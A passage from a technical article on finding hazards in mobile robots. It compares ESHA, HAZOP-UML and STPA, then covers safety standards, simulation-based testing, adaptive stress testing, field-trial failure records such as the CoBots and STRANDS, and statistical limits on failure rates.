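The method is weakest at finding hazards that come from the robot's surroundings. Guiochet notes that the diagrams do not explicitly include conditions such as the level of light, although these might change both the deviations and their consequences. Dogramadzi and colleagues had earlier criticised published analyses of the walking frame for leaving out everything unrelated to its task. The 2016 list does include a collision with someone other than the patient, so the method can identify hazards involving bystanders. An analyst using it is much less likely to consider a pet or a patch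 of sunlight that appears in none of the diagrams.

### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson and others, treats safety as a problem of control. It looks for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, even if every part works. Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2021), in *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application*, applied it to a mobile base that carries a heavy arm. In outline, their analysis has these steps:

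1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injury, damage or a failed mission.
2. Name the states that could lead to them, such as the robot being too close to a person.
3. Draw the control loops, including the people who give commands and the information they receive.
4. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, or to give it at the wrong time or for the wrong duration.
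5. Turn each unsafe case into a rule for the controller, and look for reasons why the robot might break it.

Adriaensen and colleagues analysed a robot with three modes. It can travel by itself, stand still while an operator guides its arm, or follow the operator sideways during drilling. They found that a safety stop can hide other errors. If the robot has selected the wrong mode and its position signal is also wrong, the stop keeps it still, and the operator may think it is waiting for someone to guide the arm. The errors become visible only when the stop ends. They suggest locking the arm during a safety stop, so that the operator can feel that the robot is stopped and not waiting to be guided.

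STPA also counts a needless stop as a loss, because the robot fails to complete its mission, so it is useful for finding robots that freeze. For the robot waiter, a team would ask when the command "wait" is unsafe, and one answer is when the robot is standing in front of a fire exit. The Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down for floodwater when it needed to stop. Asking when the command "continue at reduced speed" is unsafe could have exposed this rule without anyone assuming a broken sensor, if the team had included deep water among the situations it considered.

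The resulting rules still need checking against the robot's operating domain. One rule in the case study requires the robot to stop immediately if its satellite position is wrong. This may be sensible in a factory, but a delivery robot that obeyed it among tall buildings could stop in the middle of a road crossing. The robot would also have to detect that its position was wrong.

The number of combinations grows quickly here too. The case study uses six variables to describe the situation. Five have two possible values and one has three, which gives 96 situations. A team that considers both giving and withholding each of four commands in every situation has 768 cases to check. The published table has 33 rows, some of which cover several cases, and the study analyses only one of the robot's controllers. Adriaensen and colleagues say that checking every combination for every controller would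 require software.

STPA can also include the people and organisations around the robot. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* includes an analysis of a robot that works alongside people. The analysis treats failing to train an operator as an unsafe action, because an untrained person may not recognise the robot's signals or know where it is safe to stand.

### Comparing what the methods find

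On the robot waiter, the three methods would lead a team to different problems.

| Method | Main question | Example of a hazard it could find | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESHA | What is here, and how could an encounter with it go wrong? | A guide dog lies below the lidar's scan | Two of the robot's own rules that conflict |
| HAZOP-UML | What if a condition or action differs from the plan? | The customer is not holding the cup when the gripper opens | Animals, spills and glare that are not in the diagrams |
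| STPA | When would this command be unsafe? | The robot waits in front of a fire exit | Surroundings that nobody listed as a situation |

This comparison is based on the methods' questions, not on a trial in which separate teams applied each method to the same waiter. The closest evidence comes from the walking frame, for which a safety analyst and robotics experts had already done a preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler early search, in a joint workshop. The HAZOP-UML analysis turned up every hazard on their list and others, including the risk that the robot gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

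This result favours HAZOP-UML, but it cannot show how many hazards both analyses missed. That number can be estimated if two teams work independently. Suppose one team finds 12 hazards, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all the hazards. That suggests a total of about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so they probably missed about four.

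The same calculation for the walking frame would suggest that HAZOP-UML missed nothing, since it found every hazard on the other list. But both analyses came from one project, and people who share assumptions tend to overlook the same things. The count also depends on how analysts divide up hazards. Guiochet lists a fall caused by the robot separately from a fall with another cause, but another analyst could count them as one because the patient falls in both cases.

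Dogramadzi and colleagues recommend doing the environmental survey before the conventional analysis of internal failures. This order makes sense for STPA and HAZOP-UML too, because the survey can supply situations they would otherwise omit. The team should also consider how other people will respond to the robot. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* (2021) warns that a robot's odd behaviour may be harmless in itself but provoke dangerous behaviour in someone else. This happened on Oak Street when the Waymo car stopped in front of the flood and other drivers steered around it into deeper water.

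### What standards and the law require

Hazard analysis also has a legal purpose. UK law requires companies to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to Harper and Caleb-Solly, a company can defend itself by showing that a harm was not foreseeable, that further safety measures were not reasonably practicable, or that the harm lay outside its responsibility. The test is what a competent safety engineer could have identified, so trying hard is not a defence. A survey of the robot's surroundings can be evidence of what the company considered, though a gap in the survey may count against the company.

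The 2014 edition of the international standard ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including domestic service robots and machines that carry people. It lists common hazards, with separate entries for environmental conditions, wrong autonomous decisions and navigation errors. Some of the Bristol researchers helped develop the standard, and they began their work on the robot waiter to look for hazards to add to it. A manufacturer that checks only the listed hazards could miss those of a particular building.

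ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles without a malfunction, goes further by requiring developers to search for unfamiliar situations. In the standard, a "triggering condition" is a feature of a scene that sets off hazardous behaviour, such as low sun that hides a white van from a camera. The standard classifies scenes as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenes safer and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

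In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and, as published, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a machine's behaviour is designed to change after it goes on sale, the assessment must include the hazards that this could foreseeably create. Autonomous mobile machinery must either work in an enclosed, protected area or be able to detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. Cars fall under separate approval rules.

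The requirement to detect domestic animals would cover the guide dog in the café, but the regulation cannot list every hazard on a city pavement. Standards also leave much of the risk assessment method to the manufacturer. Guiochet found that the robot standards he reviewed gave no specific guidance on risk analysis techniques, and Adriaensen and colleagues make a similar point about standards for robots that work alongside people. Two companies could therefore assess the risks of the same pavement robot, and only one might identify a glass bus shelter as a hazard.

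## Searching for failures in simulation

A hazard analysis lists what a robot may encounter, but the team still has to guess how the robot will respond. Engineers can replace some of that guesswork with simulation, running the robot's own software in a virtual copy of its surroundings, thousands of times if necessary, without risk of injury. Harper and Caleb-Solly suggest turning each hazard into one or more simulated scenes.

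### What a simulated test contains

A simulated test consists of a scene, the robot's software, simulated sensors and movement, and a rule for deciding whether the behaviour was acceptable. The software computes commands as it would on the real robot. The simulator calculates the other two lines of the control loop, the next sensor reading and the next position.

A simulator models a lidar by tracing a line from the virtual sensor to the nearest surface and returning the distance, usually with random noise added. It draws an image for a camera and calculates how far the wheels carry the robot on the virtual floor. Each calculation contains assumptions. If the simulator models glass as if it were brick, the virtual lidar detects every pane, and the simulation won't show a robot driving into a glass bus shelter that its lidar missed.

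*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, describes a test for a restaurant robot. The robot starts in the kitchen with the restaurant's map loaded and receives the coordinates of Table 3. To pass, it must avoid collisions, never exceed 0.8 metres per second, stop within 0.3 metres of the table and report that it has finished.

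### Recognising behaviour nobody imagined

The restaurant robot could pass this test even after circling another table for ten minutes, because the conditions include no time limit. A time limit would catch the circling, but only someone who had thought of long delays would add one. Software testers call this the oracle problem. A developer interviewed by Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues for *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* said it was hard to tell bad behaviour from correct but strange behaviour that follows unexpected inputs.

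Rules are easiest to write for harms that everyone can name. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, required a driverless car to stay more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian at every moment. They scored each run as

score = smallest distance − 2.5 metres

so a negative score meant an unsafe run. Even this rule is rough. It measures from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side. A pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre may be almost touching the bumper or well clear of a door. A car that froze at the start of the test would get an excellent score.

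Some general checks can find odd behaviour without a description of it. The limits in this table are examples.

| Check | How to calculate it | What it could find | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | The remaining route has not become half a metre shorter in 30 seconds | A robot that freezes in front of a gap it could pass | Waiting at a red light |
| Repeated positions | The robot enters the same square metre in the same direction more than three times | A robot that shuttles between two doors | A patrol route |
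| Changed outcome after an irrelevant change | The same scene with a different carpet colour produces a different path | A cliff sensor that mistakes black carpet for a drop | Small differences between identical runs |

The carpet check is an example of metamorphic testing, in which engineers compare two runs without needing to know the correct path for either. The comparison has to allow for chance, because a check that flagged every difference could flag nearly every pair of runs. When Fremont and colleagues repeated identical simulations, the car took a slightly different path each time, even though the simulator was deterministic. They attributed this to the driving software or its connection to the simulator. Engineers also have to decide which changes should not affect a delivery robot, such as the colour of a carpet, and which should, such as the colour of a traffic light.

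### Choosing which scenes to run

Random sampling is the simplest way to choose scenes. Fremont and colleagues used Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a family of scenes and how likely each is. In their program, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses. The pedestrian sets off after 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 metres, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds, then continues. The computer draws a value from each range for every run. It can try far more timings than a person would write out, but it won't add anything the program leaves out, such as a dog or a wet road.

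Situation coverage instead measures how much of a list of situations the tests have included. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed it in *Situation coverage* (2015) because tests based on the software's own categories have the same gaps as the software. If the software distinguishes dry, wet and icy roads, engineers may test all three and never discover that it doesn't handle snow sensibly.

Alexander and colleagues describe two levels of measurement. At the large scale, engineers check whether the virtual town contains items such as trees, parked cars and a humpback bridge. At the small scale, they watch each run and record whether the robot actually overtook a parked car. They can require the tests to include every item once, or every pair or larger combination of items. Any such list assumes that the robot behaves the same way in all scenes that count as the same situation. For the corridor-centring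 rule described earlier, "corridor" would be too broad a category, because the rule fails in passages narrower than about 1.5 metres. A tester who suspected such a limit could try widths of 1.4 and 1.6 metres. Software engineers call this boundary value analysis, but Chur and colleagues found no paper that reported using it in robotics.

The evidence for situation coverage is modest. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander planted faults in the software of a simple simulated car and compared the method with random test generation. Situation coverage performed about as well as random generation, with a very slight advantage. Its main benefit may come before testing, when listing situations to cover prompts someone to ask about snow, for example. Alexander and colleagues warn that a set of easy tests can satisfy the measure, so they advise against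 relying on it alone.

Guided search uses the score of each run to choose the next scene. If a robot passes closer to a doorpost when the light is dim, the search tries dimmer light. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes such a tool, Surrealist, which its developers first built for drones and then adapted for four-legged inspection robots. The paper reports that one preliminary navigation algorithm succeeded in only 40.3% of runs in the scenes the search produced. The search chose those scenes for their difficulty, so the figure does not estimate how often the robot would fail at work.

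### A corridor, a door and one pedestrian

A small example shows how much the choice of method matters. A robot half a metre wide has to drive through a door at the end of a corridor. Three things vary:

- The door has one of ten widths, from 70 to 115 centimetres in steps of 5.
- The lighting has one of ten levels, which push the robot 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 centimetres off centre.
- A pedestrian sets off at one of 20 moments. If the two meet at the door, the robot swerves by 6 centimetres. If the pedestrian is a second early or late, it swerves by 3, and otherwise it does not swerve.

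This gives 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000 combinations, or about 33 hours of simulation at one minute a run. In the worst case, the lighting error and the swerve are in the same direction, so the robot's clearance from the doorpost is

clearance = (door width − 50)/2 − lighting error − swerve

in centimetres. It hits the doorpost when this is negative, which happens in 12 combinations, or 0.6% of them. Nine involve the narrowest door and three the next narrowest.

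A search that changes one thing at a time can start with a door of 95 centimetres, a lighting error of 5 centimetres and no meeting. It first tries all ten doors and finds that the narrowest leaves the least clearance, 5 centimetres. With that door, the worst of the ten lighting levels reduces the clearance to 1 centimetre. With that door and lighting level, one of the 20 starting moments reduces it to −5 centimetres, which is a collision. The search needs at most 40 runs.

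| Method | Runs | Collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 2,000 | All 12 |
| Random sampling | 167 on average | The first one |
| Every pair of settings at least once | 200 | 1.2 on average, possibly none |
| One change at a time | 40 at most | At least one |

Adding five walking speeds would raise the number of combinations to 10,000 but add only five runs to the search. Random sampling would need no extra runs if 0.6% of the combinations still failed.

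The search succeeds because the clearance shrinks before the robot hits anything. If the robot behaved normally until three exact settings coincided and then froze, the earlier runs would provide no clue, and the search could miss the failure. The search can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every change to a single setting gives a safer score but changing two together would cause a crash.

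### Finding the likeliest failure

The collision that the search found may be too rare to matter. Suppose 2% of doors are 70 centimetres wide, the lighting is at its darkest 1% of the time, and each starting moment has a probability of 5%. The collision then has a probability of 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 100,000. If 20% of doors are 75 centimetres wide and the lighting error is 7 centimetres 5% of the time, a collision under those conditions has a probability of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. The engineers should probably fix the more likely collision first.

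*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for the most likely path to a failure. It works on sequences of disturbances, such as sensor errors or changes in a pedestrian's pace. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ₋₁ is the state just before it, the task is to

maximise log p(x₁ | s₀) + log p(x₂ | s₁) + … + log p(x_T | s_T₋₁)

among the sequences that end in failure. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying probabilities but avoids extremely small numbers. In the corridor, the two collisions score −11.5 and −7.6, and the higher score marks the likelier one.

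The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Define what counts as a failure, which disturbances can occur, how likely each is and how long a run may last.
2. Return the simulator to its starting state.
3. Choose a disturbance, advance the simulator by one step and add the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the score.
4. Repeat step 3 until the robot fails or time runs out. If it has not failed, subtract a large penalty.
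5. Use reinforcement learning to make choices that led to high scores more likely, then go back to step 2.
6. When the budget of runs is used up, report the failure with the highest score.

Trying every sequence of events is rarely possible, so a search has to select which ones to try. If a pedestrian can slow down, keep pace or speed up at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences. The search needs little access to the robot's software. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator only has to offer three functions, which reset it, advance it by a step and report whether the run has ended.

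*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that adaptive stress testing found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods it was compared with. The study tested aircraft software, so the result may not apply to a robot on a pavement. The robot's surroundings also make it harder for engineers to supply the probabilities that the search uses. If they set the probability of a dark doorway too low, the search will rank a common failure involving one as rare.

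### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont and colleagues checked their simulated failures with a real car. They built a virtual copy of part of a test site in Concord, California, and ran 1,294 versions of the hesitating-pedestrian scene with Apollo, an open-source driving system. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe. They then chose seven cases and repeated them on the track in 23 runs with a pedestrian dummy.

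| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car braked, then crept forward while the dummy hesitated. It hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. The most common cause of unsafe runs was the planner, which alternated between yielding and overtaking. In another run, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

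Simulation clearly helped here. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and some 25 runs took another half day. If 2% of scenes are unsafe, 25 random scenes would include at least one unsafe scene only about 40% of the time. However, eight runs of two cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if the runs were independent, five out of eight would be compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 90%.

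Passing in simulation was less reassuring. One run was unsafe even though its case had been safe in simulation. The car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, measured from its centre, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. When the team fed timings recorded on the track back into the simulator, the real and simulated paths differed by roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst points. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly reproduce a slight uphill slope.

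*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports a larger mismatch between simulation and reality for a robot that navigates with a neural network. Simulation predicted about 67% of the failures that deliberate disturbances caused in the physical robot. Another 28 disturbances looked harmless in simulation but sent the real robot out of bounds. Possible reasons include differences in friction, lighting and camera behaviour.

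Comparisons like these are uncommon. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) reviews robots that search buildings for a named object and finds that several teams tested only in simulation, while others reported success on real robots without analysing the failures. One team's robot succeeded in seven of ten real trials, but the team analysed failures in detail only in simulation.

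### What developers find difficult

Afzal and colleagues interviewed 12 people at 11 companies and institutions, then excluded two whose work was not mainly about robots. Developers said they often tested robots in real places, in one case once or twice a week. These trials reveal problems that nobody would have put into a simulator. For example, one robot's hardware produced unexpected sensor data at −30 °C. The trials are also expensive and sometimes dangerous. One developer described a robot arm that hit a tester's knee.

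All ten interviewees knew the benefits of simulation, but few used it for testing. Half doubted it was realistic enough. Several preferred to record sensor data in the field and replay it to the software later. Replay uses real readings, but the recording does not change with the software's actions. If new software steers left where the old software went straight, the recorded camera images still show the view from the straight path. Replay can therefore test whether a robot recognises a lamp, but not whether it would circle one.

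A survey by the same research group, *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020), seems to contradict the interviews. About 85% of the 82 developers surveyed had used simulation for testing. But 151 people had started the questionnaire, and everyone who finished it had used a simulator, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in the subject. The developers' complaints are more informative than the percentage. Of the 28 who had decided against simulation for a project, 15 blamed a lack of time or resources and 15 a lack of realism. Other developers could not reproduce a failure because the same starting conditions led to different results, or found building the virtual surroundings too much work.

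Both studies are several years old, and simulators have improved since. But 13 experts on driverless cars, interviewed later for *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, still described many unsolved practical problems with simulation.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Learned simulators could reduce the work of building scenes. A neural network trained on recordings replaces hand-written rules for light and movement, and generates the next sensor readings from the previous ones and the vehicle's actions. Examples from 2025 include Nvidia's Cosmos and Wayve's GAIA-2.

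Waymo (2026) announced its own version that February in *The Waymo World Model*. The system adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, and produces both camera images and lidar readings. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, move other road users, or send the virtual car along a different route from the recorded one. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulated drive. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a cul-de-sac under still floodwater with floating furniture.

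Waymo describes the results as highly realistic, but the announcement gives no measurements of how closely they match real sensor readings or vehicle movement. A network can learn from video what a flooded street looks like, but video contains no lidar readings. Still water, like glass, can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor. If the network generates the strong, regular echoes of a dry road, the virtual car will detect a surface that a real lidar might miss. The simulator also has to model the water's depth and its effect on the car accurately.

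Two months after the announcement, a Waymo car drove into the flood in San Antonio. The simulated floods may still have been realistic. The company may not have simulated deep water on a fast road, or its pass rule may have accepted slowing down as a correct response, in which case the behaviour would have passed even in a perfect simulation.

Engineers could test some of these scenes by adapting Fremont and colleagues' comparison. They could drive a car towards shallow water on a closed track, generate the same approach in the simulator, and compare the lidar readings and the software's decisions. Good agreement would support using the simulator for similar floods, but it would give little reason to trust simulated tornadoes, for which there are few recordings to learn from and no practical track test. Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that if a failure never appears in a simulator, engineers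 cannot tell whether it is rare or whether an error in the simulator is preventing it from appearing.

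## What trials in real places reveal

A trial in a real place can reveal behaviour that no simulation or hazard list would have suggested, but what a team learns depends on what it counts as a failure. If a robot hesitates at every doorway for a month but never needs a repair, a team that counts hesitations may record hundreds of failures, while one that counts only repairs may record none.

### Rescue and military robots

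*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of 15 models of ground robot used in urban search and rescue or by the military. One study covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. On average, the robots ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of completing an eight-hour shift without one is about 26% for a robot that averages 6 hours between failures (e^(−8/6)) and 67% for one that averages 20 hours.

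The range partly reflects different definitions. The average depends on what counts as a failure, as Carlson (2004) states in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*. The main cause of failure also varied. In one study half the failures were in effectors, the parts that move the robot or its tools, and in another 54% were in the control system.

Carlson and Murphy divided the causes of failure into physical and human, with no category for surroundings. If rubble pulled a track off its wheels, the failure would count as physical, even though the same track might have lasted for years in a car park. They list building robots for a narrow range of conditions as a common cause, which suggests that surroundings mattered, but their summary gives no number for it. Another common cause was too little bandwidth for video, so people evidently drove some of these robots remotely. The figures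 are therefore little help in understanding software that steers by itself.

### A thousand kilometres indoors

The CoBots, four robots on wheels at Carnegie Mellon University, escorted visitors and carried objects around offices, mostly without a chaperone. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that the robots covered 1,006 kilometres in 3,199 runs between May 2011 and November 2014, on 12 floors at Carnegie Mellon and New York University.

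This record includes only failures in which an operator had to correct a robot's estimate of its own position. It would not include a CoBot that estimated its position correctly but stood in front of a crowd for ten minutes. Operators made corrections in 196 runs, or about 6%, and never more than three times in a run. The robots' maps contained only permanent features such as walls, so moving a chair did not make the map wrong.

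More than 80% of the corrections came within the first half-kilometre of a run. Biswas and Veloso attribute this mainly to operators entering an inaccurate starting position. They may be right, but short runs could also explain the pattern, since the average run was only 0.31 kilometres. If run lengths followed an exponential distribution, with many short runs and a few long ones, about 80% of the driving would fall within the first half-kilometre. Errors occurring at a constant rate per kilometre would then produce nearly the same figure.

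The 12 floors also contributed very unequally to the record. In one accuracy test, about 72% of the position checks came from a single floor, so the record is strong evidence about that floor but much weaker evidence about the others.

### Weeks without an expert

The STRANDS project tried to keep robots working for weeks at a time. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes four deployments in 2014 and 2015, two in an office in Tewkesbury, England, and two in a care home in Vienna. The robots checked fire doors, guided visitors and displayed the daily menu. They covered 116 kilometres in 104 days of operation.

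Hawes and colleagues measured total system lifetime, which is the time until the robot has a failure it cannot recover from or needs expert help that it did not request. Since a robot could achieve a long lifetime by doing nothing, they also measured the share of its permitted working time that it spent on tasks. The longest lifetime was 28 days, and the share was a little over half in both 2015 deployments.

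STRANDS runs lasted 58 hours on average, compared with 23 minutes for the CoBots, which had no automatic charging. The STRANDS runs were about 150 times as long, but their duration includes nights and charging. They covered about nine times the distance, 2.7 kilometres compared with 0.31.

Seven runs ended in 2015: two because of bugs in the project's own code, four because of other software or hardware faults, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. By this count, the surroundings caused at most one failure. In the log of navigation trouble from the same deployments, they appear to have caused many more problems.

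| Problem | What the robot did | Successful recoveries | Unsuccessful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Asked people to push it clear | 177 | 148 |
| No path found | Waited and retried, reversed along its path or asked for help | 707 | 993 |
| Stuck on carpet | Commanded higher speeds from its motors | 16 | 247 |

A recovery counted as successful if no further failure followed within a minute or a metre. The robots made 900 successful recoveries in 67.7 kilometres, or about one every 75 metres. In the office, most were near doors and desks. The unsuccessful attempts suggest that turning the wheels faster was a poor remedy, but many may have been repeats at the same spot, so they do not show how many separate carpets trapped a robot. A team that recorded only the ends of runs would have missed nearly all of these events.

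### Smaller and newer records

*Sobi* (2021) describes a robot that patrolled one floor during office hours. It travelled 66.6 kilometres and needed a supervisor's help four times, twice because software errors stopped it from returning to its charger.

In *AutoInspect* (2024), a walking robot inspected an industrial site. People intervened 25 times, and the team graded 12 interventions as minor, nine as serious and four as fatal. A fatal intervention meant restarting all the software or rebooting a computer. *AutoInspect* reports an average of 78 hours between serious or fatal interventions, which adds up to about 1,014 hours for all 13, but the robot was on missions for only 13 hours. Measured against mission time, a serious or fatal intervention happened about once an hour.

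| Record | Robots and place | Extent | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy | 15 models in rescue and military use | Ten studies | Varied | One every 6 to 20 hours |
| Biswas and Veloso | Four robots, mainly in university offices | 1,006 km | Operator corrects the position estimate | 196 of 3,199 runs affected |
| Hawes and colleagues | Service robots in an office and a care home | 116 km | Unrecoverable failure or unrequested expert help | 43 runs, the longest 28 days |
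| *Sobi* | One robot on an office floor | 66.6 km | Supervisor has to help | Four interventions |
| *AutoInspect* | One walking robot at an industrial site | 13.6 km | Person intervenes | 25 interventions, 12 of them minor |

These results cannot support a ranking of the robots, because each team counted something different.

No operator of delivery, warehouse or farm robots appears to have published a comparable record, with distances, failure counts and a definition of failure, for 2025 or 2026. Research trials from these years are often short. *osmAG-Nav* (2026) reports that an indoor robot completed nine of ten long routes, each taking about seven and a half minutes, and concludes that the system is reliable. But nine successes in ten are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 39%, at 95% confidence.

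*Pilot results* (Carey, 2022) reports that delivery robots completed 3,000 trips in trials in Pittsburgh, Detroit, San Jose and Miami-Dade County without a reported pedestrian safety incident. It also reports that street design and upkeep could hold back larger deployments. This supports the view that surroundings limit such robots, but the paper does not give the number of trips on which a bad kerb or broken pavement caused trouble.

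### Surroundings or broken parts

For *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, Wienke and Wrede (2017) asked developers in January 2015 why their robots failed. Hardware faults received the highest ratings, followed by problems such as wrong configuration and poor coordination between programs. The researchers left surroundings out of the options because they did not regard them as a defect in any component. But when developers could add causes in their own words, eight answers mentioned complex or changing surroundings, more than any other added cause.

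The survey cannot show how common such failures are. Only 61 people completed it, of whom 86% were university researchers or doctoral students and 7%, about four people, worked in industry. Wienke and Wrede recruited respondents through research mailing lists and warn against applying the results to finished commercial products. The answers are also impressions from memory. Some developers reported minutes or hours between failures and others days or weeks, possibly because some included idle time, as the 78-hour average in *AutoInspect* does.

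A failure can come from both a robot's hardware and its surroundings. In *Few common failure cases in mobile robots*, Parasuraman (2015) describes a robot whose computer overheated and shut down in a warm conference room. The computer failed, but it might have kept working in a cooler room. He also describes a clear case of misleading surroundings, in which a laser scanner returned false distances from black paint and water, and the planner used them to choose a path.

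In such cases, the team can record which part stopped working and, separately, what was unusual about the place. They can then repeat the run with the same robot elsewhere, and with a replacement part in the same place. If only the change of place fixes the problem, the surroundings are the likely cause.

### Designing a trial to meet the unexpected

Researchers have often learned how to run public trials by making avoidable mistakes. Liang and colleagues tried to record this knowledge in a checklist. The team, which claims 42 years of combined experience, began with lists of steps from its own public trials in North America and Europe. It sorted the steps into a table by phase (before, during and after the trial) and area (the robot, the people studied and the public site). The team then interviewed six other experts for an hour each and revised the table, mostly by adding to it. The finished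 table has 48 topics.

The checklist recommends visiting the site at the hour when the robot will work, because a station that is empty at midnight may be crowded at rush hour. It also recommends looking for gutters, stairs and tactile paving, trying the wireless connection in several places, and testing the robot there before the trial starts. One of the researchers, Sydney Thompson, used the checklist for a trial in a university rotunda in 2025. A motor still overheated because the space was busier than any in which the team had tested the robot, and the robot had to move more than expected. This trial shows that the checklist is usable, but not whether it prevents failures, because nobody ran a similar trial without it.

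Driving a robot further at one site is a poor substitute for testing it at more sites. Suppose one site in 20 has a feature that confuses the robot, such as a mirrored wall. A trial at a single randomly chosen site has a 5% chance of including that feature, whether the robot drives 10 kilometres or 10,000. Testing at ten random sites raises the chance to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and reaching 95% takes 59 sites. The same applies to seasons, because a summer trial cannot include snow or wet leaves however long the robot drives each day.

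Long trials help reveal faults that build up slowly. In the *AutoInspect* trial, heat gradually slowed the computer, which exposed a bug in the software that estimates position. The developers thought they might never have found the bug without a long deployment.

Observers should log odd behaviour as well as faults, with the time, place, weather, crowd and software version. During Thompson's trial, the robot's handlers noted that on a rainy day more people than usual stood in the rotunda instead of walking through it. A fault log would have left this out, although the standing crowd could explain why a robot found fewer gaps that day. Passers-by may behave differently when a person stands beside the robot, so cameras and sensor logs are useful too. The CoBots, for example, recorded their planned paths and motor commands 20 times a second.

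A staged rollout limits the harm from faults that the early trials miss. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 kilometres. Five robots that each drive 20 kilometres a day would encounter it about once in 100 days, so a company that expands after one month without problems could easily deploy its whole fleet before discovering the fault. The company should base the length of each stage on the distance driven and the range of conditions encountered, and decide in advance which events will stop the expansion.

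### What a distance without failures supports

Suppose a robot has an average of λ failures per kilometre, and that failures are independent and conditions do not change. The chance of driving d kilometres without a failure is then

P(no failure) = e^(−λd)

At 95% confidence, the highest event rate compatible with a clean record is the rate λ at which the chance of driving a distance d without an event is 0.05. This gives λ = 3.0/d, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. For a robot that drives 1,000 kilometres without an event, the upper limit is therefore about 3 events per 1,000 kilometres. If the true rate were higher, a clean record over that distance would occur less than 5% of the time.

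With one event, the calculation has to include the chance of seeing either none or one:

e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05

where m is the expected number of events over the whole distance. This gives m = 4.7.

| Events seen | Upper limit after 1,000 km | Distance needed to support a rate below 1 per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 per 1,000 km | 3.0 million km |
| 1 | 4.7 per 1,000 km | 4.7 million km |
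| 5 | 10.5 per 1,000 km | 10.5 million km |

After one of Coco's delivery robots broke a bus shelter in Chicago, the company told Popular Science that this was its first collision with "a structure like this" in more than one million miles of deliveries. If the claim is accurate, it is compatible with a rate of up to about 4.7 such collisions per million miles. At that upper rate, the fleet would have about 47 in another ten million miles under the same conditions.

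The claim also covers only collisions with structures. The same article mentions videos of delivery robots getting lost, struggling to cross streets and spinning their wheels in snow, and one of a Coco robot in floodwater, none of which would count.

The assumption that conditions stay the same can fail when a robot moves to a new city. Suppose a robot drives into one in every 100,000 glass shelters it passes. In a city where it passes one every ten miles, it has one collision per million miles. In a city with two shelters per mile, it has 20 collisions per million miles, more than four times the limit from the earlier record. The statistics were correct for the first city, but the company measured exposure in miles when the risk depended on how many glass shelters the robot passed.

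Coco's robots spend about a week mapping pavements, ramps and obstacles before starting in a new city, according to Semafor's *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*. That should find many permanent obstacles, but if the week is dry, Coco won't learn how rain on glass affects the robots. The article also describes a new model that drives without a human driver. Miles that earlier robots covered with people steering are weak evidence of how the new model will behave. A major software update raises the same problem, because the robots drove the earlier miles on different software.

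One way to make the calculation more useful is to estimate a separate rate for each condition. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, a report from Carnegie Mellon, extends the average time to failure in this way. If a share wᵢ of the driving takes place in condition i, where the failure rate is λᵢ, the overall rate is

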